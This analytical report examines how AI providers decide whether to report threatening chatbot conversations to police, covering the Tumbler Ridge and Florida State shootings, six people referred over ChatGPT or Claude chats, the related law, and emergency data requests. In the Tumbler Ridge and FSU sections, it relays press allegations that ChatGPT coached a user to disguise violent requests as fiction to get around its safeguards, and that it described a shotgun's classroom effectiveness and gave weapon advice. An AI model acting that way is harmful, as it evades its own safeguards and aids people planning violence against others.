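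### What OpenAI has admitted about Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI told AP (2026) that its abuse detection had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". The company considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, but concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for referral.

In her letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary did not say when Van Rootselaar created the second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack, or describe the messages in it.

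Van Rootselaar shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then drove to the local secondary school and killed five students and an education assistant. Around two dozen other people were injured, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

OpenAI had two meetings with the provincial government that week about opening an office in the province. *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented ‘horrific’ Tumbler Ridge* (CFJC Today, 2026) gives Premier David Eby's timeline. The first meeting was on the afternoon of the attack, shortly before police announced an active shooter. The second was the next day, a couple of hours after police named Van Rootselaar. Eby said the company raised no concerns at either meeting. On February 12, it asked his office how to contact the RCMP.

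The company's representatives at those meetings may not have known about the account, since staff who discuss office space don't normally handle banned users. But the request for a contact shows that OpenAI had no established way to reach the police force responsible for much of Canada.

The FBI told the RCMP on February 15 that OpenAI had found two accounts, according to police documents described in CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). In a later document, an officer citing a February 20 Wall Street Journal article wrote that OpenAI had reviewed and banned one of the accounts the previous June. Police may therefore have learned about the review from the newspaper, but the documents are heavily redacted, so OpenAI could have told them earlier. On March 6, a judge gave the company 14 days to hand over records from both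 accounts.

Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI to Ottawa for a meeting on February 24. Afterwards, the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would make changes itself if the company didn't make them very quickly (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting.

Altman apologized in a letter that the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines (2026) published on April 24. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Altman did not say that a referral would have prevented the attack, or explain why his staff had decided against one.

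### What newspapers and plaintiffs add

The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed Van Rootselaar's account. Van Rootselaar had described gun violence scenarios over several days. Some of the employees saw a risk of real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. The managers declined, according to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral but hasn't said how many employees wanted one.

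People who were at the school during the attack made a more serious allegation in 30 lawsuits filed in September 2026. They say OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. That team handles public relations and politics. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

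OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. Kwon said the investigators report to him, and he denied that politics or public relations had played any part. In the quoted statement, he does not say whether investigators recommended a referral.

If the investigators did find the threat credible, managers applied the threshold differently from the staff with the relevant training. Rewriting the threshold would not fix that, because managers could still overrule staff under the new wording. If the investigators were divided, as the Journal's account suggests, managers had to settle a hard case, and some investigators would have disagreed with either decision.

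OpenAI has not published the conversations, which would help settle the matter. In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones described what it said were exchanges between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT. In one, the chatbot vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. Mother Jones did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026).

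A request for a violent story would, on its own, have given a reviewer reason to doubt that the threat was credible. If the June conversations also showed the chatbot suggesting the story as a disguise, the reviewer would have had reason to distrust the fictional framing. But that advice might come from the second account, which OpenAI says it didn't know about.

A later media report alleges that ChatGPT also gave advice on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the shooting (covered by Joveski, 2026, in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). The first account had been closed since June, so at least the latest of these exchanges would have to come from another account.

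### Why OpenAI did not call the police

Besides its threshold, OpenAI cited users' privacy as a reason for caution. Mother Jones (2026), citing the Journal's reporting, adds that the company also pointed to the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause individuals and families.

The second reason deserves more consideration than it got after the attack. If police question a teenager about violent stories she wrote, her parents may be terrified and she may stop confiding in anyone. Michael German, a civil liberties advocate and former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that police have also reacted badly to justified reports.

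An unnamed source in Canadian law enforcement told the magazine that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by sending the user to another chatbot. No public evidence proves that motive, although a ban protects OpenAI more than it protects a potential victim.

Police had already been to the house several times, which OpenAI could not have known, so an unneeded police visit was also less of a concern in this case.

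### Which step failed

| Step | First account, June 2025 | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software flagged the conversations | OpenAI was unaware of the account until after the attack |
| Human review | Staff read the conversations and discussed a referral | No known review |
| Threshold | OpenAI decided that the case fell below it | Nobody is known to have applied it |
| Account control | OpenAI banned the user | The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT |

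Detection worked the first time, and people reviewed the case. If the Journal is right that a dozen people discussed it, that suggests some of them took it seriously and the review was fairly thorough. The provider didn't refer the case to police because of how the threshold for referral was worded, how managers applied it, or both.

The June decision may have been correct on timing. The attack was eight months away, and no public evidence shows that Van Rootselaar had chosen a date by then. A reviewer who took "imminent" to mean days or weeks would have had to conclude that the threat was not imminent. The main weakness of an imminence test is that it can exclude someone who is dangerous but not yet ready, and a provider that doesn't keep watching that person may never get another chance to apply the test.

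OpenAI's failure to recognize the banned user's second account therefore probably mattered as much as the threshold. If it had linked the two accounts, reviewers could have read messages written closer to the attack and known that she had made an effort to return after being banned for violence. OpenAI has promised to improve its detection of repeat violators.

### Would OpenAI refer the account now?

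Outsiders can't check O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account to police, because they have neither the conversations nor its full criteria for referral. She also wrote the statement under pressure from the ministers who had just summoned the company.

O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", which was before the shooting. The company may therefore have been using looser criteria while Van Rootselaar was still alive and her banned account was still in its records. O'Leary's promise covers an account "discovered today", and she didn't mention reviewing users whom OpenAI had banned for violence under the old criteria.

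If OpenAI adopted the new criteria before February, reviewing those bans again might have led to a referral in time. Such a review would take little extra work for any provider that lowers its threshold, since its software has already found the accounts and its staff have already read the worst messages. It is unclear from the letter exactly when the new criteria took effect, so OpenAI may not have missed an opportunity here.

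### Could police have stopped the attack?

Officers had gone to Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health and apprehended her more than once for assessment under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, according to My Mountain View Now's *RCMP identify suspect in Tumbler Ridge shooting that left 9 dead*. In 2023 they went there after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms, Mother Jones reports. Police had also seized guns from the home about two years before the attack. They returned the guns after the lawful owner petitioned for them, an RCMP commander told Global News.

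This history is the best argument that a referral would have helped. OpenAI had the violent conversations but knew little about the user. The police knew about her mental health and the guns in the house, but there is no sign that they knew about the conversations. An officer who had all of this information would have had a much stronger reason to act than either OpenAI or the police did.

Under Canadian law, officers could have visited her and asked questions, or taken her for another assessment if she seemed mentally ill and likely to endanger someone. They could also have asked a judge for a warrant to seize weapons on safety grounds, which doesn't require a criminal charge.

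Any of these steps might have failed. CTV News reported that the shotgun used at the home was one of the firearms kept there and that police had never seized it. Police had also never seized the main gun used at the school, and they didn't know where it came from. A search in June 2025 might have found the shotgun, if it was in the house by then, but missed the main gun used at the school. Guns seized earlier had been returned to their owner, and earlier hospital assessments had not prevented the attack. To prevent it, the effect of a police visit would have had to last eight months.

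Eby said that "from the outside" OpenAI seemed to have had the opportunity to prevent the killings. I think that is fair if "opportunity" means a chance, but too strong if it means that a phone call would have saved eight lives. The RCMP said in July 2026 that charges were still possible and that it would take part in a planned coroner's inquest (CTV News, *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation*, 2026). The inquest could establish what OpenAI's reviewers read and what local officers would have done with it.

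### Florida State University

Less is known about what OpenAI saw before the shooting at Florida State University on April 17, 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, had exchanged about 13,000 messages with ChatGPT since March 2024, according to News From The States.

A few of these messages look alarming in hindsight. Ikner asked when the student union would be busiest and what happens to school shooters in court, and he wrote about suicide. The night before the attack, he told ChatGPT he believed God had given up on him. About three minutes before the shooting started, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun, and ChatGPT gave him instructions.

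OpenAI says that after learning of the shooting, it identified an account believed to be Ikner's and gave the information to police. That statement doesn't establish whether the account had been flagged before the shooting. Software might never have flagged it, or a reviewer might have dismissed a flag, having no reason to connect the user with a future attack. The Miami Herald reports that the plaintiffs in one lawsuit allege ChatGPT "failed to flag Ikner as a risk", but people outside the company would have trouble knowing whether that is true before OpenAI hands over its records.

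The public evidence does not show that OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in the Florida case, so it does not count as a missed threat in the sense used here. OpenAI may instead have failed to detect the signs, which a lower threshold for referral would not fix.

The last question could hardly have led to a useful referral. Three minutes is too short for a provider to flag the question, have a person review it and call police, and for police to respond. A question about a shotgun's safety catch is also ordinary on its own. If a useful referral was possible, it had to be based on the earlier messages taken together.

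Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. CyberScoop reports that his office subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on user harm and cooperation with police for the year before the attack. The documents could show what test OpenAI's staff applied before the company publicly described one in August 2025.

Mother Jones mentions two other attackers who used ChatGPT. One was a military veteran who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The other was a boy in Finland who made hundreds of queries over nearly four months before stabbing three girls at his school that May. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's staff saw any of these conversations before the attacks. The magazine also suggests that AI companies may miss warning signs in business accounts, because customers pay partly for the promise that the company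 will rarely look at their data. At the time, OpenAI had more than nine million users on such plans.

### Buffalo and Uvalde

Official inquiries into two mass shootings in May 2022 found earlier versions of the same problems on social platforms.

A white supremacist killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. According to the state attorney general's investigation, he had planned the attack for months in a private Discord server that he used as a diary. No other users saw it until he invited some in about half an hour before the shooting, so nobody could have reported it to Discord earlier, and the company didn't find it on its own. Chatbot conversations are similar in that other users generally can't see or report them.

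Police had received a separate warning in 2021, when the gunman wrote about murder-suicide in a school assignment. State police took him for a psychiatric evaluation. He said he had been joking, the hospital released him, and he later bought a rifle legally.

Ten days after the Buffalo shooting, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. He had spent months threatening and harassing people online, including on Yubo, a livestreaming app popular with teenagers, and some acquaintances had nicknamed him "school shooter". A committee of the Texas House of Representatives found no evidence that anyone had told police about his online behavior. It also found no sign that any platform had restricted him or reported him to the authorities. The committee couldn't establish how often other users had complained about him, but some Yubo users told reporters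 that they had complained.

If those users were right, Yubo had an advantage over OpenAI because the people he threatened were frightened and told the company. A victim's complaint is far better evidence than a classifier's score, but it doesn't help if staff treat it as a quarrel between teenagers.

### Warnings that reached the FBI

A referral can also fail after police receive it. The FBI had two warnings about the gunman who killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, on February 14, 2018.

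The first report came in September 2017 from a man who had found a comment on his YouTube channel in which the commenter said he was going to be a professional school shooter. The username was the future gunman's own name. Agents interviewed the man, searched their databases, decided they couldn't identify the commenter, and closed the case.

The second warning, in January 2018, was much more detailed. A woman close to the gunman phoned the FBI's public tip line, described his guns, disturbing posts and talk of killing, and said she feared he would shoot up a school. The employee who took the call found the earlier YouTube tip. After a discussion with a supervisor, tip line staff closed the matter without telling the FBI's Miami office. Two days after the shooting, the FBI admitted that it had not followed its own procedures. The Justice Department later agreed to pay victims and their families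 about $127.5 million.

The caller supplied nearly all the information a provider usually lacks. She knew the young man, knew he had guns, and could explain why he frightened her. The same office may not have done better with a few pages of ChatGPT messages.

The case of Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, is closer to a modern referral because the platform itself sent the warnings. Its lawyers told Congress that it had referred violent content to the FBI more than 50 times in the weeks before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. One of the referred posts called for an armed force to gather near Washington.

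In 2023, the majority staff of a Senate committee concluded that the FBI had received serious warnings, including from Parler, and had failed to assess them properly or alert other agencies. Parler had already said that it warned the FBI, though it had an obvious interest in saying so because Apple, Google and Amazon had just cut it off for failing to control violent posts.

Both cases weaken the assumption that a provider can prevent an attack by reporting a threat. If a lower reporting threshold brings the FBI many more weak tips, someone who has already closed thirty that day may miss a serious one like the January 2018 call.

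### What cases found after an attack can show

These cases show that a user can return after a ban, that managers can decline to make a referral some of their staff want, and that an FBI employee can connect two tips about the same man and still close the file. One example is enough to show that each failure can happen, even if it is rare.

These cases can't show how often such failures happen, because people only looked into them after an attack. Suppose Van Rootselaar was one of 500 users OpenAI banned in 2025 over similarly worrying conversations, and the only one who went on to kill people. The public would learn only about her. To judge whether staff should have recognized the danger she posed, an investigator would need to read the other 499 users' conversations and see whether anything set hers apart. If nothing did, a rule that led OpenAI to report her to police would have led it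 to report the other 499 as well.

Reporters and lawyers also select the worst messages. An article about the Florida case can quote a handful of Ikner's 13,000 messages, and the danger will seem obvious to a reader who sees only those. A reviewer before the attack would have had to find them among all the others, without knowing that there was anything to find.

People find it hard to ignore an outcome they know, even when they try. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending. People tended to think the ending they were given had been likely all along, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Anyone who now reads the June 2025 conversations, including OpenAI's own executives, will have the same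 difficulty.

A list of famous failures also leaves out the harmless users whom providers were right not to report and any attacks that referrals prevented. OpenAI could supply some of this missing information by publishing how many users its staff considered reporting in 2025, how many of those it banned without a referral, and how many later came to police attention for violence. It has published none of these figures.

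## What has happened to people reported over their AI conversations?

Press reports describe six people whom police investigated or heard about because an AI provider reported, or very probably reported, what they had typed to a chatbot. These six are a tiny sample, since OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. They are also unusual, because journalists learned of them when armed officers turned up, prosecutors filed a charge, or a newspaper obtained the police report.

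| Case | What the user wrote | What police found | What followed | What the user says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, April 2026 | A threat to an intelligence agent | No weapon | Armed arrest; prosecutors dropped the case; involuntary hospitalization | Not known |
| San Francisco, August 2026 | He had a rifle and was targeting Anthropic's chief executive | Not known | No arrest or charge by September 4 | He was joking |
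| Namyangju, South Korea, November 2026 | He would blow up Anthropic's headquarters | No explosives | Police closed the case | He was swearing at Claude as a joke |
| Florida, Darren Zhou | He would kill his former girlfriend and had bought three guns | Not known | Guilty plea and probation | His lawyer says he owned no guns |
| Espírito Santo, Brazil, June 2026 | According to police, he planned to kill his son | Four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose | 54 days in custody | He denies guilt |
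| Lee County, Florida, September 2026 | She would "shoot up" the sheriff's office and had a new gun | Not known | Felony charge | She used Claude as a diary |

The first, fourth and fifth cases involved ChatGPT and the other three involved Claude. The table leaves out people reported by someone other than the provider. In 2025, for example, police in DeLand, Florida, arrested a 13-year-old after his school's monitoring software flagged that he had asked ChatGPT how to kill a friend in class.

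### Three cases without charges

On November 24, 2026, a man in his 40s in Namyangju, near Seoul, lost his temper with Claude. He wrote that he would come to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up, and would send explosives by freight, according to *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026). Anthropic told the FBI, which asked South Korea's National Police Agency for help, and Korean police used the man's IP address to find him.

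*Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026) reports that officers reached the man's apartment at about 11 a.m. on December 2, with a tactical unit on standby. They found nothing dangerous. He reportedly told them he had been angry about Claude's answers and "was just swearing at it as a joke". They decided he posed no danger and ended the investigation on the spot.

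The Korean reports say Anthropic acted immediately. If so, the FBI or the Korean police took most of the eight days between the message and the visit. A parcel can cross the Pacific in less than eight days, so the visit might have come too late if he had meant what he wrote.

Moon reports that on the day of the visit, Korean police were still considering whether they could charge him, because he had made the threat to a chatbot and not in public. In 2025 South Korea made it a crime to publicly threaten the lives or safety of an unspecified or large number of people, and a private chat is hard to call public. A day later, New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), an AFP story, reported that police had closed the case, so a charge now seems unlikely.

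Most of what is known about the San Francisco case comes from a September 4 article in the San Francisco Standard, a local news site that obtained the police report and contacted the user. The user had told Claude he had bought an AR-15 and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights", according to the investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw, who recounts the Standard's findings in The American Prospect. The user told the Standard that he was "just fucking around".

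Anthropic told police that a user "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. Boguslaw writes that the company refused to show officers the messages, citing an internal policy, so police had only the company's summary of the threat against it. That summary is broader than the words quoted in the press, which concern one man. The user may have threatened other employees too, but officers couldn't check that without getting the messages some other way, such as with a warrant.

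The Stored Communications Act doesn't explain why Anthropic refused to hand over the messages, because the Act treats a paraphrase like the message itself. If the emergency exception allowed the company to describe the threat, it also allowed the company to share the messages that contained it. Withholding them protected some of the user's privacy, but it also hid any context that made the remark look like a joke, which could have helped him.

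In Strasbourg, the dropped case is consistent with the involuntary hospitalization. Prosecutors need evidence of a crime, whereas involuntary treatment depends on a person's illness and the resulting risk or need for care. Both outcomes are possible whether or not the man was a danger to the agent.

### When the provider is also the target

Anthropic reported threats against itself in two of the three known Claude cases. None of the three ChatGPT users is known to have threatened OpenAI.

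The company has reason to worry. Days after the San Francisco user's messages, security guards stopped a different man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. There is also an innocent explanation for the pattern, which is that a person annoyed with Claude is likely to threaten the company that makes it.

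A reviewer may find it hard to assess a threat against her own colleagues as calmly as one against a stranger. If she dismisses it and is wrong, people she knows may die. A company could reduce this problem by having an outside threat assessor read such cases before it calls the police, if there is time.

Boguslaw describes a wider effort by Anthropic to track people who might threaten it. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it follows concerning behavior over time to catch escalation early. According to the Journal, Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police. Boguslaw objects that this monitoring extends to activists, and he cites a podcast interview in which a security manager described rerouting an executive around a protest. The warning about the protest came from a contractor, Samdesk, not from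 anyone's chat with Claude. His article does not show that Anthropic searches users' conversations for critics of the company, which would be much more troubling.

### A guilty plea

Of the six cases, only Darren Zhou's is known to have ended in a conviction. He pleaded guilty, but his plea doesn't establish that he would have killed his former girlfriend, because a person can commit the crime of making a threat without planning to carry it out.

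His lawyer says he owned no guns. If so, the most alarming detail in his messages was false, but OpenAI's reviewers would have been reckless to assume he was lying.

The referral may also have helped the woman, whatever his intentions were. OpenAI could not use the emergency exception to send her his messages, but police could warn her. She could then decide whether to stay with a friend or change her locks. A court that puts someone on probation can usually also order him to stay away from the person he threatened.

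### Two contested accusations

At 5:10 a.m. on September 26, the woman in Lee County wrote to Claude that she would shoot up the sheriff's office "right [expletive] now". At 1:07 the next morning, she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. The wording and times come from the arrest report, as described in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026).

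A reviewer could read these messages in opposite ways. Twenty hours after announcing an attack "right now", the woman was still at home typing, which suggests she was venting. But she also said she had spent some of that time getting a gun. From the text alone, it was reasonable to worry more after the second message than the first.

Constantin reports that prosecutors charged a Florida woman with a felony on September 30, four days after the first message, and that her arraignment was set for November 2. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counts hers as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August.

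The sheriff's office, the alleged target of the threat, arrested her, and one of its intelligence detectives took over the investigation. Police often investigate threats against themselves, but here the sheriff also said publicly that AI users are "never truly anonymous" while the charge was new and untested.

The farmer in Brazil spent 54 days in custody. Police had about two months of his messages, far more than the two messages quoted in the Lee County case. His lawyer says investigators received only the farmer's side of the conversations. If that is right, nobody deciding whether to keep him in jail could see ChatGPT's replies.

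The alleged victim was an eight-year-old whose father could easily get to him, and police believed the attack was planned for the day after the arrest. Detaining the father briefly while they investigated was therefore easy to justify. Holding him for 54 days is harder to justify if police had only part of the conversation, because they could have asked OpenAI for the rest.

### How a private message can be a criminal threat

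The Lee County woman says she was writing in a diary. This explains her behavior and may also be her best legal argument. In Florida, people can't be prosecuted for a threat they keep in a notebook in their desk, because they haven't sent it anywhere.

She was charged under Florida Statute 836.10, which makes it a crime to send, post or transmit a written or electronic threat "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". The threat must be to kill or injure someone, or to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, but the target doesn't have to see it.

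Florida's law used to cover only threats sent to the person threatened or to that person's family. In 2016 a state appeals court threw out a case against a teenager who had tweeted about shooting up a school, because the tweets hadn't gone to the people they threatened. Legislators broadened the law in 2018, after the Parkland shooting, and again in 2021. They were thinking of public posts, but the words "may be viewed by another person" are broad enough for prosecutors to try to apply them to messages sent to a chatbot.

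They argue that the woman sent her message to a company's computers, where staff could read it, and one of them did. They also argue that she had been warned, because Anthropic tells users that it may share their data with the authorities.

The defense can answer that "may be viewed" must require more than access by a technology company's staff. Otherwise a person could commit a felony by saving an angry letter in an online folder or in her email drafts, since staff can sometimes read those files too. Florida law also requires courts to interpret an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favor. This is a strong argument, although "transmit" fits a message to Claude better than it fits a draft that nobody was meant to receive.

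In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution also allows the government to punish a threat only if the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. A user who believed that only software would see her message could say that she hadn't considered how any person would take it.

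News coverage weakens that defense over time. A user in early 2025 could plausibly say that she had never heard of a chatbot company calling the police, but that is harder to say for someone who has read about the Lee County arrest. A prosecutor would still have to show that this defendant knew about the risk, and many people read neither the news nor the terms of service.

A defendant can also argue that nobody should have taken the words seriously. In 1969 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Robert Watts, an 18-year-old who had told a crowd that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Court called this crude political exaggeration, noting that the remark was conditional and that the crowd had laughed. The San Francisco user reportedly used a similar image, but he also said that he had bought the rifle. His chat had no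 audience whose reaction a court could consider, so the court would have to judge his tone from the rest of the conversation. That gives the provider another reason to preserve and share it.

A defendant who argues that the provider had no right to read the chat will probably fail. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, and courts generally allow police to use evidence that a private company found on its own. The defense would need to show that the company was acting as an agent of the police. Even if the company broke the Stored Communications Act by making the report, the Act doesn't let a judge exclude the messages from a trial for that reason.

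Florida requires that a message "may be viewed" by another person, so a provider's ability to read its users' messages helps establish part of the offense. If the woman had typed the same words into a service whose employees couldn't read them, she would have been just as angry and dangerous, but prosecutors would have had trouble showing that anyone else could view the message.

### What counts as a mistake when nothing happens

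None of the six is known to have attacked anyone after the referral, but this doesn't show that the referrals were mistaken. The San Francisco user may never have meant what he wrote, he may have meant it for one evening and then calmed down, or he may have abandoned a plan once he knew that Anthropic had told the police. In all three cases he would have attacked no one and would probably have told a reporter that he was joking.

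A denial is weak evidence, because nearly everyone whom police question about a threat has a reason to call it a joke, including people who meant it. The Buffalo gunman gave evaluators that explanation a year before his attack.

Facts that police can check are more useful. California keeps records of gun sales, so officers in San Francisco could have checked whether the user had legally bought a rifle. In Florida, deputies could look for the new gun. A user who has lied about owning a weapon is less able to attack soon and may have been exaggerating about other things too.

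Even a thorough home search leaves some doubt about whether a person is dangerous. As an invented example, suppose that police search the homes of 100 people reported by providers, 10 of whom would otherwise attack someone. Eight of those 10 have a gun at home, as do 30 of the other 90, since about a third of American adults own one. Police find guns in 38 homes, but only 8 of those 38 people (21%) are dangerous, and the rest are ordinary gun owners. They find no gun in the other 62 homes, which is reassuring, but 2 of those people (about 3%) are still dangerous.

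Criminal charges are also a poor guide to whether a referral was correct, because they don't establish whether the person was dangerous. Zhou's conviction shows that he broke the law, but he may still have posed no danger. The Strasbourg prosecutors dropped their case because questions to an AI weren't enough for a prosecution, which leaves open what the man would have done.

On the public evidence, the Namyangju case comes closest to a mistaken referral. Police visited the man, searched for explosives, found none and concluded that he was not dangerous. His threat was also implausible, since he was on the other side of the Pacific and was complaining about a chatbot's answers. Anthropic's decision to report him may still have been defensible, because its staff couldn't search his apartment and ignoring a real bomb threat could lead to serious harm.

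The Strasbourg case is less clear because of the hospitalization, and the San Francisco case is less clear because so little is known about what police checked. The accusations in Lee County and Brazil are still contested, and calling either case a mistake or a success would mean judging it before a court does.

According to Brinsa, an Anthropic spokesperson described the San Francisco referral as "our safeguards process working as intended". That is true if the process is meant to report messages that look serious to a reviewer. But it doesn't show whether the man was dangerous, and Anthropic had no obvious way to know.

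Providers also have a reason to report cases they doubt. In remarks to the Standard quoted by Common Dreams, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said that AI companies face "significant liability" if they stay silent and a crime follows. He also said that as the companies become more disliked, they come under more pressure to disclose too much, even though they know police shouldn't be targeting some of the people they name. If he is right, a provider may report someone its own reviewers think is probably harmless, and nobody outside will be able to tell that report from one about someone the reviewers believed was a threat.

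### What a referral does to the person reported

A referral can send armed officers to someone's door with alarming but incomplete information about that person. Tactical police made the arrest in Strasbourg and stood by in Namyangju. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the six cases, but such visits can be fatal. In 2017 a hoaxer gave police in Wichita, Kansas, the address of a house he had never visited and said he had killed his father and was holding hostages there. An officer shot dead Andrew Finch, an unarmed man who had come to the door to see what was happening. A provider's referral is sincere, unlike that call, but officers who expect a gunman may be just as frightened.

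When police have time, they can lower this risk, for example by phoning first or sending an officer with a mental health worker to talk to the person. If the threat names a victim and a weapon, they may reasonably decide that a warning would let an attacker escape or attack sooner. The precautions that protect a harmless user are therefore hardest to take in the cases that look most serious, which are also the ones providers are most likely to refer.

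Jail can do lasting damage before any court decides whether the person is guilty. A farmer who spends 54 days in custody may miss a harvest, and an employee jailed for a week may lose her job. Even an acquittal doesn't remove the news stories. The Lee County woman's private messages have appeared in national and international coverage, and future employers may see the charge without learning how the case ended.

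In January 2010 Paul Chambers, worried about missing a flight, joked on Twitter that he would blow up an English airport if it didn't reopen in time. Airport staff didn't find the threat credible, but they still passed it to police because their procedures called for it. Officers arrested him at work, a court convicted him, and he lost his job. The High Court overturned the conviction in 2012, two and a half years after the tweet. Everyone who handled the case could say that the next person would make the real decision, and a provider that sends a doubtful case to the FBI may reason the same way.

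Some people need hospitalization, but evidence suggests it can harm patients whose need for it is less clear. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied involuntary hospitalization in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by comparing similar people who happened to see doctors more or less inclined to hospitalize. Among patients whom some doctors would have hospitalized and others would have released, hospitalization roughly doubled the risk of a violent-crime charge within three months and raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose at least as much. The paper suggests that losing work or housing may be part of the reason.

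The Pennsylvania study's finding of harm may not hold in France or for people who arrive because of a chatbot conversation, and it doesn't apply to patients whom almost any doctor would admit. But a lower reporting threshold would mostly add borderline cases, the group in which the study found harm.

Referrals may also affect people whom nobody reports. Other people use chatbots as diaries, as the woman in Lee County did, and some use them as therapists. If they learn that an angry message can lead to an arrest, some will stop writing about their anger. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, although reading them was legal. Nobody knows how large the effect is for chatbots. Some people who stop may talk to a friend or a doctor instead, which could be an improvement.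 But a man who is ashamed of violent thoughts may have chosen the chatbot because he couldn't tell a person, and if he stops typing, nobody will suggest that he get help.

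## How do emergency requests from police work, and how have impostors abused them?

Provider staff who receive an emergency request from police may have only a stranger's account of the threat, whereas they have at least read the threats they refer to police themselves. Suppose a detective writes at 2 a.m. that a 15-year-old girl has left home after sending her mother a goodbye message, and asks where she last logged in. The person on duty has to decide quickly whether the girl is in danger, whether the login data would help find her, and whether the request really came from a detective.

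### How a provider handles a request

The details OpenAI requires, described earlier, are fairly standard. According to its *Global Government Requests Report* (2016), Facebook already required police to describe the emergency and explain how disclosure might prevent harm. That explanation also limits what a provider should release. The girl's latest IP address might lead officers to the house where she is staying, but her messages from last year probably wouldn't.

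Large companies have specialists to check these requests. Meta's Law Enforcement Response Team reviews each request individually and can get help from lawyers, according to Meta's *Government Requests for User Data*. Apple has an emergency team on duty around the clock. OpenAI takes police requests through an online portal run by a company called Kodex.

Meta and OpenAI normally tell users about a request before releasing their data, but both make an exception for emergencies. The exception is sensible when a warning could endanger a hostage, but it also means that the user, who is best placed to recognize a bogus request, may not hear about it in time.

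The Stored Communications Act lets a provider refuse an emergency request. The detective can then add the missing details and ask again, or seek a warrant. In the meantime, he can have the provider preserve the data, which OpenAI does for 90 days, with one extension. Some US judges approve warrants electronically within an hour, so a refusal may delay police only briefly when they are investigating a crime. But a warrant generally requires evidence of a crime, and there may not have been one when a suicidal teenager leaves home. In that case, police may have no quick alternative to an emergency request.

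Delay can also damage a provider's reputation. After a man abducted 18-year-old Kelsey Smith in Kansas in 2007, her phone company took about four days to give police her phone's location. Searchers then found her body within an hour. A faster answer might not have saved her, but many states have since passed laws requiring phone companies to release location data in such emergencies.

### How often providers hand over data

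The rates below come from Apple's and OpenAI's transparency reports for late 2024 and late 2025. The older Google figure comes from a court filing, EFF's *Exhibit E* (2017).

| Provider and origin of requests | Period | Emergency requests | Requests answered with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, worldwide | July–December 2025 | 3,343 | 2,652 (79%) |
| Apple, United States | July–December 2025 | 1,143 | 856 (75%) |
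| Apple, United Kingdom | July–December 2025 | 1,009 | 865 (86%) |
| Apple, India | July–December 2025 | 17 | 4 (24%) |
| OpenAI | July–December 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Google, United States | January–June 2017 | 475 | 80% |

OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but its *Trust & transparency* page lists only the total. Anthropic received none in the second half of 2025.

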